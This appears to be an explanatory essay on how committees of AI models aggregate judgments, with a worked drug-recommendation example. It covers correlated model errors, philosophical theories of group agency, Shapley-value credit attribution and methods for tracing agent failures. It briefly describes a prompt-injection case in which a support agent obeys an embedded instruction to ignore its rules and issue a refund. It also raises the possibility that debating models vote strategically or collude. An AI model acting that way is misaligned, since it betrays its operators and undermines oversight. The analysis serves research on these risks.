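| Rule | How often the committee recommends the drug | Divergence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct majority vote on the recommendation | 48.5% | 0% |
| Premise-based rule | 61.5% | 13.0% |
| One fixed member decides | 49.0% | 25.0% |
| Veto rule | 11.8% | 36.7% |

Under the veto rule or a single decisive member, the committee's view on each question depends only on the members' votes on that question. Both rules still depart from the majority more often than the premise-based rule does. For example, the veto rule departs from the majority whenever exactly two members support the recommendation.

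A third premise that each member also accepts with probability 0.7 raises the premise-based rule's divergence rate to about 21%. In about 1.9% of cases, the committee then recommends a drug that all three members reject. This happens only when each member rejects exactly one premise and no two members reject the same one, which has probability 6 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3)³.

Larger committees of independent members can diverge from their members much more often. List calculated the rate when each member accepts both premises with probability 0.49 and each premise alone with probability 0.20, which is close to the case above. The rate rises from 11.8% for three members to 35.7% for 11 and 58.0% for 101, and approaches 100% as the group grows. In a very large group, about 69% of members accept each premise but only 49% accept both, so a majority almost always accepts each premise and rejects the conclusion.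 If the probability of accepting both is 0.51 instead, the rate for 11 members is still 34.3%, but it eventually falls towards zero as the group grows because a majority then tends to accept the conclusion too.

The divergence rate also depends on the facts of each case. If 0.7 is each member's chance of being right about a premise, the calculation above applies only to patients for whom the drug is both effective and safe. If the drug is effective but unsafe, equally accurate members accept p with probability 0.7 and q with probability 0.3, and the rate falls to 5.6%. If the drug is neither effective nor safe, the rate falls to 2.4%. A hospital's overall rate would therefore depend on which patients it treats.

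A committee can be right when it departs from its members. Whenever the premise-based rule and a direct vote differ here, the committee recommends the drug and most members oppose it, so the committee is right if the drug is both effective and safe, and the majority is right otherwise. List, building on work by Bovens and Rabinowicz, also considers whether a group reaches the right verdict for the right reasons, with correct judgments on both premises. By that standard, the premise-based rule is always at least as reliable as a direct vote.

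### What changes when models make the same mistakes

All these rates assume independent members. If the members always give the same answers, the premise-based rule's divergence rate is zero. It is also zero if they always agree on just one of the two premises, say p. If they all accept p, the recommendation depends only on q for every member and for the committee, and if they all reject p, every member and the committee reject the recommendation.

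List points out that the rate also falls greatly when each member's judgments on p and q depend strongly on each other. In the extreme case, where each member is right about p exactly when it is right about q, the premise-based rule and a direct vote always agree.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 human annotators gave most often.

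The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, nine votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent ones. The majority of the nine was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the models had the same individual accuracy but independent errors, after allowing for some items being harder than others. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need to know the correct answers to identify that model.

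Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, and models from the same company were on average only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers or making the models' outputs more random hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple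 majority on another.

Kohli did not measure a divergence rate, because the models answered separate questions that were not linked as premises and conclusions. But the results suggest that calculations that assume the models are independent are a poor guide to real committees. They also show that correlated models can still disagree often. The nine models were not unanimous on 681 of the 1,000 items, although Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite rates of disagreement between 16% and 38% for pairs of similarly accurate leading models on multiple-choice tests.

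Correlation between members could change the divergence rate in the running example. Suppose that in a fraction c of cases all three members share one set of judgments, and in the rest they judge independently as before. The correlation between two members' judgments on a premise is then c. The divergence rate becomes (1 − c) × 13.0%, because the committee can diverge from its members only in the independent cases. If c is 0.391, as in Kohli's main test, the rate is about 7.9%. Other patterns of dependence with the same average correlation would give different rates.

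Correlation reduces the committee's benefit in the same proportion. If the drug is effective and safe, a single member recommends it with probability 0.49, and the premise-based committee of independent members recommends it with probability 0.615, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. With c at 0.391, the gain shrinks to 7.6 points. With identical members, the gain and the divergence rate are both zero.

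A low divergence rate can therefore mean that the members share the same errors. If each model misjudges a premise with probability 0.3, three independent models all misjudge it in 2.7% of cases, but three identical ones do so in 30%. The user can't tell from a unanimous answer whether the models are all right or all wrong.

Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels with correlated errors and found fewer splits with at least two votes on each side, but they note that positive correlation between pairs of members does not by itself guarantee this. Members can also differ in ways that make divergence more common. If M2 is usually strict about safety, M3 is usually strict about effectiveness and M1 usually accepts both premises, the running example's pattern could recur in patient after patient.

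A low rate thus depends on the particular members and questions, and the premise-based rule does not guarantee it. A developer might start with three copies of one model that always agree, then replace two of them with different models to make the members' errors more independent. Under the same rule, the committee could then begin to recommend drugs that most of its members oppose.

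## Whether the stated position belongs to the committee, to a member or to no one

After the committee recommends the drug, the doctor might write in the patient's notes, "The committee thinks this drug is suitable." M2 and M3 hold the opposite view, so the note cannot simply describe the models' individual views. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence can be literally true of a group.

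In *Three Kinds of Collective Attitudes* (2014), List distinguishes three things people can mean when they say that a group believes or wants something. An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' individual attitudes, like a poll result. It need not guide anyone's actions, and the members may not know about it. A common attitude is one that all the members hold, with common awareness among them that they all hold it. A corporate attitude is held by the group itself, as an agent with its own beliefs and goals.

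A belief that is widespread among a group's members is not automatically the group's belief, as an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert shows. A college has a Library Committee and a Food Committee with exactly the same members. Most of them believe that the students eat too much starch, and all of them know that most believe it. The Food Committee has adopted that view at a meeting, but the Library Committee has no view on starch. A group can also adopt a position that none of its members holds. Pettit's employees each opposed giving up a pay rise, but their rule committed them to giving it up.

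### Which attitudes a committee of models can have

If the members of a committee all answer a question, the committee has an aggregate attitude on it. In the running example, two of the three models oppose the recommendation, and a direct vote would have made this aggregate attitude the committee's stated position. The premise-based rule makes the committee support the recommendation instead, so its stated position must be something other than its aggregate attitude.

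A common attitude requires more than unanimity, because the members must also know that they agree. If a program runs one model ten times and gets the same answer each time, no run has any information about the others. Models that read one another's answers in a debate come closer to a common attitude, because each can then report that they all agree and that the others have seen this too. In Microsoft's Council mode, the judge model tells the user where the two reports agree, but the models that wrote the reports may not be told.

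When a chair model writes the answer, the position may be the chair's alone. On a view associated with Thomas Hobbes, a group becomes an agent by authorising someone to speak for it. According to Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit considers this a "redundant realism", since statements about the individuals already express everything that such a group's agency involves. If a chair is free to disregard the other models, "the chair recommends the drug" is a complete description of the position. The same can be true of a root agent that combines its subagents' findings, especially if no other agent considered the recommendation.

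### What a corporate attitude requires

For List and Pettit, an agent needs representations of how things are, motivations for how things should be, and a capacity to act on both. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, traces their way of identifying agents to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as an opponent that knows the rules and wants to win, because tracing the electricity through its circuits would take far too long. On this view, a system is an agent if treating it as one is the most reliable way to predict what it will do.

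List and Pettit set three standards that a group must meet for this to work. Its beliefs should fit the available evidence, its attitudes should be consistent, and someone must be able to act on its behalf. The discursive dilemma matters to their argument because of the consistency standard. When a group overrules most of its members to stay consistent, their views on the question do not explain what it does.

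A one-off vote falls well short of these standards. Suppose a program asks M1, M2 and M3 once whether to recommend the drug, prints the majority answer and stops. The program keeps no earlier judgments that a new one would have to agree with. It has no goal that would lead it to choose one action over another, and it cannot respond if the patient develops a rash. The only way to predict its answer is to predict how the three models will vote.

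A standing committee could meet all three standards. Suppose the hospital keeps the committee running, stores its judgments, gives it new test results and lets it order further tests. The committee accepts p on Monday and q on Tuesday, so it recommends the drug on Wednesday. On Thursday a blood test suggests the drug is damaging the patient's kidneys. The committee rejects q, withdraws its recommendation and orders a second test. An observer could predict this response from the committee's goal of treating the patient safely and its new belief about the kidneys, without knowing which models had changed their votes.

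Besides memory, the committee would need a way to detect and resolve conflicts. Pettit favours deliberation, in which members learn that their votes conflict, discuss the problem and vote again. A program could do this with models by returning the three majority results to them and asking for a consistent set.

### Whose purpose the committee serves

An inconsistent set of majorities is not always a failure of the group. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether a diving event should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two viewers want the diving, two oppose dropping *Game of Thrones*, and two oppose dropping *Mad Men*. This may be a problem for the station, but the viewers have done nothing irrational, because they are not trying to run a schedule together. The inconsistency would become theirs if they pooled their money and bought the station.

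List and Pettit therefore begin with groups whose members have a joint intention. Each member intends that they together promote some purpose, and intends to do its own part. Each forms these intentions because it believes the others have similar intentions, and the members have common awareness of all this.

M1, M2 and M3 are more like the station's viewers than its owners. The hospital chose the purpose and needs advice that does not contradict itself. A model that receives only the question "Is this drug safe?" has no information that a committee exists. Agents whose prompts describe a shared task and one another's roles may come closer to having a joint intention, if a stable disposition to pursue the task and rely on the others counts as one.

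Townsend finds a further difficulty in Pettit's account of how groups become agents. In Pettit's account, the members notice that their majorities conflict, and the group adopts a procedure that makes its views consistent. But it seems that only an existing agent could adopt a procedure. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person also depends on recognition by others. A committee of models partly avoids the difficulty about adopting a procedure, because a developer can write one before the committee answers any question. On Dennett's account, it makes no difference whether the resulting consistency is the developer's achievement, since programmers also wrote the chess computer's instructions.

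### Moen's case for explaining groups through their members

The main objection to List and Pettit in *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) is that members respond strategically to the group's procedure. Suppose M2 and M3 care mainly about whether the committee recommends the drug, and each knows how the others will vote. Under the premise-based rule, each can block the recommendation by falsely denying the premise it accepts, as M2 could in the earlier example. The committee then withholds the drug, just as it would after a direct vote.

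Now suppose that M2 mainly wants the committee to accept premise p, and M3 mainly wants it to accept premise q. Under the premise-based rule they can vote honestly, and the committee recommends the drug. Under a conclusion-based rule, the committee votes on the recommendation and then adjusts its views on the premises to match. M2 and M3 would therefore vote for a recommendation they oppose, so that the committee does not give up a premise.

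| What M2 and M3 care about | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | Withhold | Withhold |
| The premises | Recommend | Recommend |

In both rows the result depends on the members' aims, not on the rule. Moen concludes that the members control the group's attitudes, and that treating the group as an agent obscures this. He extends the argument to a distance-based rule, which adopts the consistent set of judgments that differs least from the members' own. In the running example, honest votes produce a three-way tie under this rule, because accepting everything, only p or only q differs from the members' judgments in four places each time. The committee would therefore also need a way to break the tie.

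One of these strategies requires an inconsistent ballot. Under the conclusion-based rule, M2 would have to vote yes on p, no on q and yes on "p and q". A program that accepts only consistent ballots would block this, but it would not stop M2 and M3 from falsely voting no on the premises.

Strategic voting can also make a group deny what all its members know. Moen describes a political party deciding whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It will do so only if emissions cause global warming, the cuts would not harm the economy, and the cuts would not intolerably restrict individual liberty. All three party members believe that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the policy. To make sure that the party rejects it, these two vote against every premise, so the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. Someone who treats the party as a rational agent with access to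 the evidence would not expect this denial, which is explained by what the two members wanted.

Moen also considers a case without strategic voting, in which separate subgroups decide separate premises. He accepts that this is unusual among human groups, but committees of models with divided roles work in much this way. If M2 alone decides whether the drug is likely to work and M3 alone decides whether it is safe, the committee can accept both premises and recommend the drug although both models oppose it. Moen treats a belief that all the members reject as a sign that the group has malfunctioned. It is a weaker sign here, because each model's objection concerns a question that the committee assigned to the other. If M2 knows more about effectiveness and M3 more about safety, the committee may be better informed than either model.

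List and Pettit proposed two remedies for strategic voting. One is to choose a rule that suits what the members care about, such as the premise-based rule for members who care about premises. The other is to change what they care about, for example by creating a culture that approves of honest voting. Moen replies that under the first remedy the outcome still depends on the members' preferences, and that the second works only if members know one another's sincere views, want one another's approval, and receive it for voting honestly. He doubts that they will receive it when most members welcome the result of the dishonest votes.

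However, Moen accepts that if members preferred to vote honestly on every proposition, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and making sense of the group would require treating it as an agent. This case matters for committees of models because a developer has some control over what each model knows. A model that sees only the question "Is this drug likely to work?", and not the rule or the other votes, cannot plan a false answer around them. But a model that reads the others' answers in a debate has much of the information that strategic voting requires, and experiments are needed to show whether it would use that information to mislead the committee.

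Debate could also produce false group beliefs if models merely tend to conform. List and Pettit describe a group whose members all accept p but vote against it, because each expects the others to do so and slightly prefers to go along. This can happen even if none of them cares about any further decision.

A group-level explanation may still be useful even when facts about the members explain what the group does. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson argue that explanations at different levels can complement each other. Moen does not dispute this in general, but he thinks strategic voting makes group-level explanations too unreliable. His objection is therefore strongest where members know the rule and care about the result, and weakest where they answer separate questions honestly.

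### What the aggregation theorems leave open

Another objection is that, even if members vote honestly, the theorems don't show that group attitudes are irreducible. To find out what a group has decided, an observer normally has to know how its members voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision. A crowd's behaviour may reveal that it is angry, but watching a regulator's staff would not reveal a decision to ban a drug. If observers can identify a group's intentions only by applying a rule to its members' attitudes, then when the rule produces a contradiction, the natural conclusion is that the group has contradictory intentions. The theorems would then show that groups are less rational than individuals, and would give no reason to credit groups with independent minds.

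Real courts provide some support for this reading. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949) that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result."

List and Pettit can reply that the premise-based procedure is also a rule, and that it produces consistent judgments which can still differ from the majority's view of the conclusion. They accept set-wise supervenience, so they do not need group attitudes to be independent of every rule. The objection is more damaging when a group has no fixed procedure, because it is then unclear what makes a consistent set of beliefs the group's own. When a committee of models uses a voting rule, anyone with access to the program can read the rule. If the rule is a majority vote on each question, the doctor gets the answers yes, yes and no.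 The committee's position is then inconsistent, and an observer would be wrong to credit it with a coherent belief about the drug.

### The problem of the first belief

The philosopher Arto Laitinen raised a different problem in 2014, for theories in which groups form their beliefs one at a time by a decision procedure. If a group's beliefs are distinct from its members', a new group cannot start with theirs, so its first decision gives it exactly one belief. But many philosophers hold that nothing can have just one belief. To believe that a drug is safe, for example, one must also have beliefs about medicines, bodies and harm. A single belief might therefore not be a belief at all, or might have no definite content. Even if it had content, the group would have no other beliefs with which to understand it.

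One reply is to use a less demanding definition of belief. List and Pettit define beliefs as representational states, and a simple system can have one such state without having many others. On this definition, the committee's first judgment can be a belief, but so can the states of very simple machines. The reply also does not show that the committee understands its judgment, and many philosophers consider such understanding necessary for moral responsibility.

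A second reply, suggested by Pettit, is that a group's judgments inherit definite content from the shared language its members use to express them. But this explains only how other people, such as the doctor, can understand the committee's first recommendation. Laitinen compares such groups to chess pawns, which have a meaningful role in the game without being players.

A third possibility is that the group inherits the beliefs its members share. A new committee of language models would then start with many beliefs, since the models agree on many ordinary facts. But this makes it harder to distinguish common attitudes from corporate ones. Gilbert's Library Committee, for example, would have a view on starch, although it never considered the question. In a narrower version, the group inherits only shared beliefs about what words mean. A change in the members' usage could then change how the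 group understands its own decisions, without any decision by the group.

The problem is most serious for a committee that answers one question and stops. A standing committee can store hundreds of judgments that constrain one another, and by the objection's standard these could eventually form a web of beliefs. A chair model already has such a web when the committee takes its first question, but any understanding would then be the chair's, not the committee's.

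### Testing whether a group behaves like one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent if a simpler model, which represents the group as a single rational agent, correctly predicts how the group behaves, even when someone intervenes to change the members or their circumstances. Their test does not depend on what the group understands.

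The test compares two causal models. The detailed one represents each member separately, and the simple one replaces them with a single agent. One mapping, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. Another, ω, does the same for interventions. For every intervention y that ω covers, the following must hold:

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after y) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(y).

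Changing the members and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying the change and then applying it to the single agent. When outcomes are random, the two results must have the same probability distribution. The single agent must also be rational, which in the main version means that it always chooses what maximises its expected utility, given everything else in the model. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes meets this condition whatever it does, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs in at least some circumstances.

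A group can behave as if it has a goal that none of its members has. In one common type of machine learning system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor aims only for a high predicted reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the whole system behaves like a single agent that maximises the actual reward.

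Members can share a goal without forming a collective agent. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if they both choose option A, 2 if they both choose option B, and nothing if they choose differently. They can get stuck on A, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B, so treating the pair as one agent would wrongly predict B. That prediction becomes correct if each agent takes into account how the other will respond to its choice. A committee of copies of one model, all with the same instructions, therefore does not automatically act as one agent.

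Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen of country c has the utility

a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q²,

where q_c is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers lowered the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might do, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They compared this with a simple model in which each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how to translate the citizens' new preferences into preferences for the countries. The researchers then tested its predictions on 500 other sets. As a baseline, they used the prediction that pollution would stay at its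 original level, or at its original average when the voting rule was random.

| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best strategy, and the country maximises their total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
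| Random dictator | The preferences of one randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries. The voters were simulated utility functions, not language models.

The result for VCG is the least surprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility function assumed for the country. A perfect match therefore exists, and the network only had to find it. Under median voting a perfect match isn't guaranteed, so the low error there is better evidence that the method can detect a group that behaves like an agent.

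The random dictator result is harder to interpret because a country pursues the goals of one rational citizen after each draw, but the next draw may select someone with different goals. The baseline error is several times higher than for the other rules, which suggests that much of the error comes from the draw itself. A country with a permanent dictator would pass the test perfectly, because it would behave like one agent with a utility function of the required form. On the realist view as Moen presents it, such a country is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are the dictator's. The test therefore measures whether a group behaves like one agent, not whether its views are independent of any one member's.

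The simulated citizens also voted on a single quantity, so the experiment provides little evidence about committees that must keep connected judgments consistent. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language models only as a future application. One example is a safety method in which two models argue to expose each other's errors. If they colluded, they might act as one agent with a different goal. To test the drug committee, a researcher could make M2 stricter about safety or supply new evidence of side effects, then check whether one fixed trade-off between benefit and risk predicts the committee's advice.

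### How to word the attribution

Each of these views supports a different sentence about the running example.

| View | An accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| Aggregate attitude | "Two of the three models advise against the drug." |
| Common attitude | "The models agree that a suitable drug must be both effective and safe," if each knows that the others accept this standard |
| Corporate attitude (List and Pettit) | "The committee judges that the patient should have the drug, because it judges the drug likely to work and safe." |
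| Members only (Moen) | "M1 and M2 reported that the drug is likely to work, M1 and M3 reported that it is safe, and the rule turned these reports into a recommendation." |
| Meaning from shared language only | "The committee's output means that the patient should have the drug." |
| Behavioural test (Jørgensen and colleagues) | "In the changes tested, the committee responded like one agent that weighs benefit against risk, with this average error." |

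These accounts differ most clearly in the earlier case with three premises, where the committee recommends a drug that all three models advise against. On List and Pettit's account, the recommendation can still be the committee's own view. If only members have views, it is nobody's view, even though the program printed it and the doctor may act on it.

The sentence about the members' reports is true whichever view is right, because List and Pettit also accept that the members' judgments and the rule produce the position. "The committee judges" also implies that the committee will continue to treat the drug as effective and safe when it answers related questions, and that it will withdraw the recommendation if it gives up either premise. The doctor can check whether it does. A standing committee that consults its earlier decisions may well do both. If the committee votes once and keeps no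 record, the doctor has no reason to expect either, and the note should record only that the committee's procedure returned a recommendation.

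## Whether any member can explain the committee's position

If the doctor asks why the committee recommends the drug, they could be asking for a member's reasons for its own judgments, the causes of the committee's verdict, or the committee's justification. When one honest adviser makes a recommendation, a single answer often covers all three, but here the answers differ. M2's reasons support withholding the drug. The verdict was caused by the members' votes on the premises, including one of M2's, and by the premise-based rule. The committee's justification is that the drug is safe and likely to work. A majority accepts each half of that justification, but only M1 accepts both.

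### How opponents of the recommendation helped to produce it

A member's judgment is pivotal if changing it alone would change the committee's verdict. In the following table, one judgment changes at a time and the other five stay the same.

| Judgment changed | New vote on that premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M1 rejects p | 1 to 2 | Withhold |
| M1 rejects q | 1 to 2 | Withhold |
| M2 rejects p | 1 to 2 | Withhold |
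| M2 accepts q | 3 to 0 | Recommend |
| M3 accepts p | 3 to 0 | Recommend |
| M3 rejects q | 1 to 2 | Withhold |

M2 and M3 both oppose the recommendation, yet each is pivotal for it because the premise it accepts would have failed without its vote. Their objections made no difference, since the committee would still have recommended the drug if M2 had considered it safe or M3 had expected it to work. M1 is pivotal on both premises, but each would have failed by two votes to one if M2 and M3 had rejected both.

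M2 cannot tell from its own reasoning whether its vote for p was pivotal. The vote was pivotal only because M3 rejected p, and M3 could have accepted p without anything about M2 changing. To explain the verdict, M2 would need to know the other votes and the rule. It could then give the doctor a correct explanation, but so could anyone else with that information.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers often divide the credit for a joint result by the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the members join the committee one at a time. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it joins, taken over all possible orders. For a committee N with n members, the value for member i is

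φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and v(S) is the result when only the members of S take part. Here v(S) is 1 if the committee recommends the drug and 0 if it does not. The members' values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the result with everyone present and the result with no one present.

The rule still needs three votes on each premise, so anyone who calculates v(S) must decide how an absent member votes. Suppose an absent member rejects both premises. M1 and M2 can then pass p but not q, M1 and M3 can pass q but not p, and M2 and M3 can pass neither. Only all three together produce the recommendation, so in any order of joining, the last member gets all the credit. Each member is last in two of the six possible orders and so has a value of 1/3. The two members who oppose the recommendation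 therefore get 2/3 of the credit for it between them.

Now suppose that an absent member is counted as accepting both premises. The committee then recommends the drug even with no one present. Only one real member rejects each premise, so the members' votes never change this recommendation, and every member's value is 0.

We could also replace each absent member with a typical model that accepts each premise independently with probability 0.7, as in the earlier divergence-rate calculation. Then v(S) is the probability of a recommendation, which is 0.615 with no real members and 1 with all three. M1 receives 0.326 of this 0.385 difference, and M2 and M3 receive only 0.030 each.

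The shares also depend on what counts as a contributor. Suppose we divide the credit among the six judgments on the premises and count an absent judgment as a rejection. The recommendation then requires exactly four of the judgments: M1's and M2's acceptance of p, and M1's and M3's acceptance of q. Each of the four receives 1/4 of the credit, so M1 receives 1/2 in total.

| Contributors | What replaces an absent contributor | M1 | M2 | M3 |
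|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A member that rejects both premises | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Members | A member that accepts both premises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Members | A typical model | 0.326 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Single judgments | A rejection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A claim such as "M2 caused the recommendation" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what M2 is being compared with. The recommendation would have been different if M2 had been replaced by a model that rejected both premises, but the same if the replacement had accepted both. A developer considering a particular replacement for M2 should compare M2's votes with that model's likely votes.

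In some methods the baseline depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) treats the outcome as undesirable and assumes that absent agents do whatever makes it least likely. In its example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because braking was more likely to stop the first car. Mu and Najib suggest the opposite assumption for desirable outcomes. On the drug committee, each member would then receive 1/3 if the recommendation counts as undesirable and nothing if it counts as desirable.

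The doctor also could not tell from the Shapley values whether the committee was unanimous or two of its members objected. If all three models accepted both premises, and absent members counted as rejecting both, any two models would be enough for a recommendation and each would again receive 1/3. The values don't measure blame either, since M2 contributed to the recommendation even though it judged the drug unsafe.

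### Finding causes by running the agents again

In the drug committee, anyone can recalculate the verdict after changing a vote. In a real agent system, a changed message may alter every later message, and the same model may respond differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore runs the system again. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent committed to it in the previous step.

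The procedure for single steps works as follows:

1. Record what the agent saw before each step, what it did and what its tools returned. Score the outcome between 0 and 1 with a function that the user supplies.
2. Choose a step, keep all earlier actions as they were, and have the same model choose its action at that step again. Let the run continue from there, and repeat this many times.
3. Estimate how often the outcome is bad and how far this differs from the original run, with confidence intervals.
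4. Do the same for every other step. The cause is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero.

The last rule is necessary because a new choice at one step leads to new choices at all later steps, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The latest step with a clear effect is the last point where a different choice could still have made the run succeed.

This procedure can't divide the credit between steps that cause a failure only in combination, so Shah also estimates Shapley values, with the steps as contributors. For any set S of steps, the program keeps the actions in S, has the model choose the others again, and estimates the probability of a bad outcome. It adds steps to S in random orders, each paired with its reverse, and averages each step's effect on that probability.

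Shah tested both procedures on small artificial models with known causes. The single-step procedure correctly identified the middle step of a three-step model as decisive. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps received estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about 0. The total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. These tests show that the estimators work where their assumptions hold, but Shah gives no accuracy figure for real agent runs.

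Choosing again would reveal little about a committee whose members have stable judgments. M2 would accept p every time, so the committee would still recommend the drug, and M2's measured effect would be zero even though its judgment is pivotal. The procedure measures how much depended on chance at each step. To test whether M2 is pivotal, a researcher has to force a different answer or substitute another model, and Shah's software allows both.

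Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to a saved state, change only the supposed cause and let the run continue, or to use a method validated against such reruns.

Restoring the state is hard because a saved copy can omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a program that used an unreliable tool, and restored five copies of each with the same random seed as the original run. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the program's position in its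 sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final outcome was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how much such differences would affect a committee of models.

A rerun also cannot identify a cause that the researcher never varies. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied simulated payment agents that sometimes lost money because a message about a payment arrived late or not at all. A method that varied only the agents' actions attributed the loss to the agent in every such case, because it could not represent a late or missing message as a cause. Sharma used fixed programs instead of language models, but the same limit applies to the drug committee's rule. A method that varies only M1, M2 and M3 divides all the credit among them and leaves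 out the developer's choice of rule, although the verdict also depends on that choice.

### Tracing what each agent contributed to the answer

Reruns take a lot of computation, and removing an agent can change what all the others do. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a method that needs only a single completed run. It starts with the parts of the final answer that earn points under a scoring guide. A language model traces each part back through the agents' messages and judges whether an agent introduced the content, passed it on or derived it from earlier content. A program then finds the smallest groups of agents whose contributions are enough to support each part, and divides the points using the Shapley formula.

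In one example, agent B supplies a piece of evidence and agent E uses it to write the scored part of the answer. Agent C also rewrites the evidence, but E's answer does not need the rewritten version. B and E therefore each receive half the credit, and C receives none.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical cases. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers. The test favoured the method because this design met the conditions under which the method should match the ordinary Shapley value. The researchers compared several methods with exact Shapley values, which they calculated by scoring every subset of agents.

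| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Average model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| One language model judging all contributions | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing content | 0.814 | 13.7 |

They also tried four more complex workflows, with 50 cases each, that had no exact division of credit. They inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time and measured how far the final score fell. The drops matched the calculated contributions well for medium and strong errors (average correlation 0.868) and less well for weak ones (0.612). Removing an agent was sometimes a misleading test of its importance. If two agents supplied the same essential information, the system could work without either one, so both seemed unimportant. An agent that contributed little content could still ruin the answer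 if it controlled an important step.

On the drug committee, the result would depend on how the tracing model represented the votes. M1 and M2 both state that the drug is likely to work. If either statement were enough to support p in the tracing model, and either M1's or M3's statement were enough to support q, M1 could apparently support the recommendation alone. The Shapley values would then be 2/3 for M1 and 1/6 for each of the others. But the rule requires two votes for each premise. If the tracing model included that requirement, every member would be necessary and each would receive 1/3. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness when they inspected their method's worst errors. In some of these errors, the method missed one of several routes to the same result.

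### How accurately current methods find the responsible agent

Much of the research on agent systems looks for the mistake that made a task fail. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs, created by inserting errors into successful ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), only errors that made the run fail were kept.

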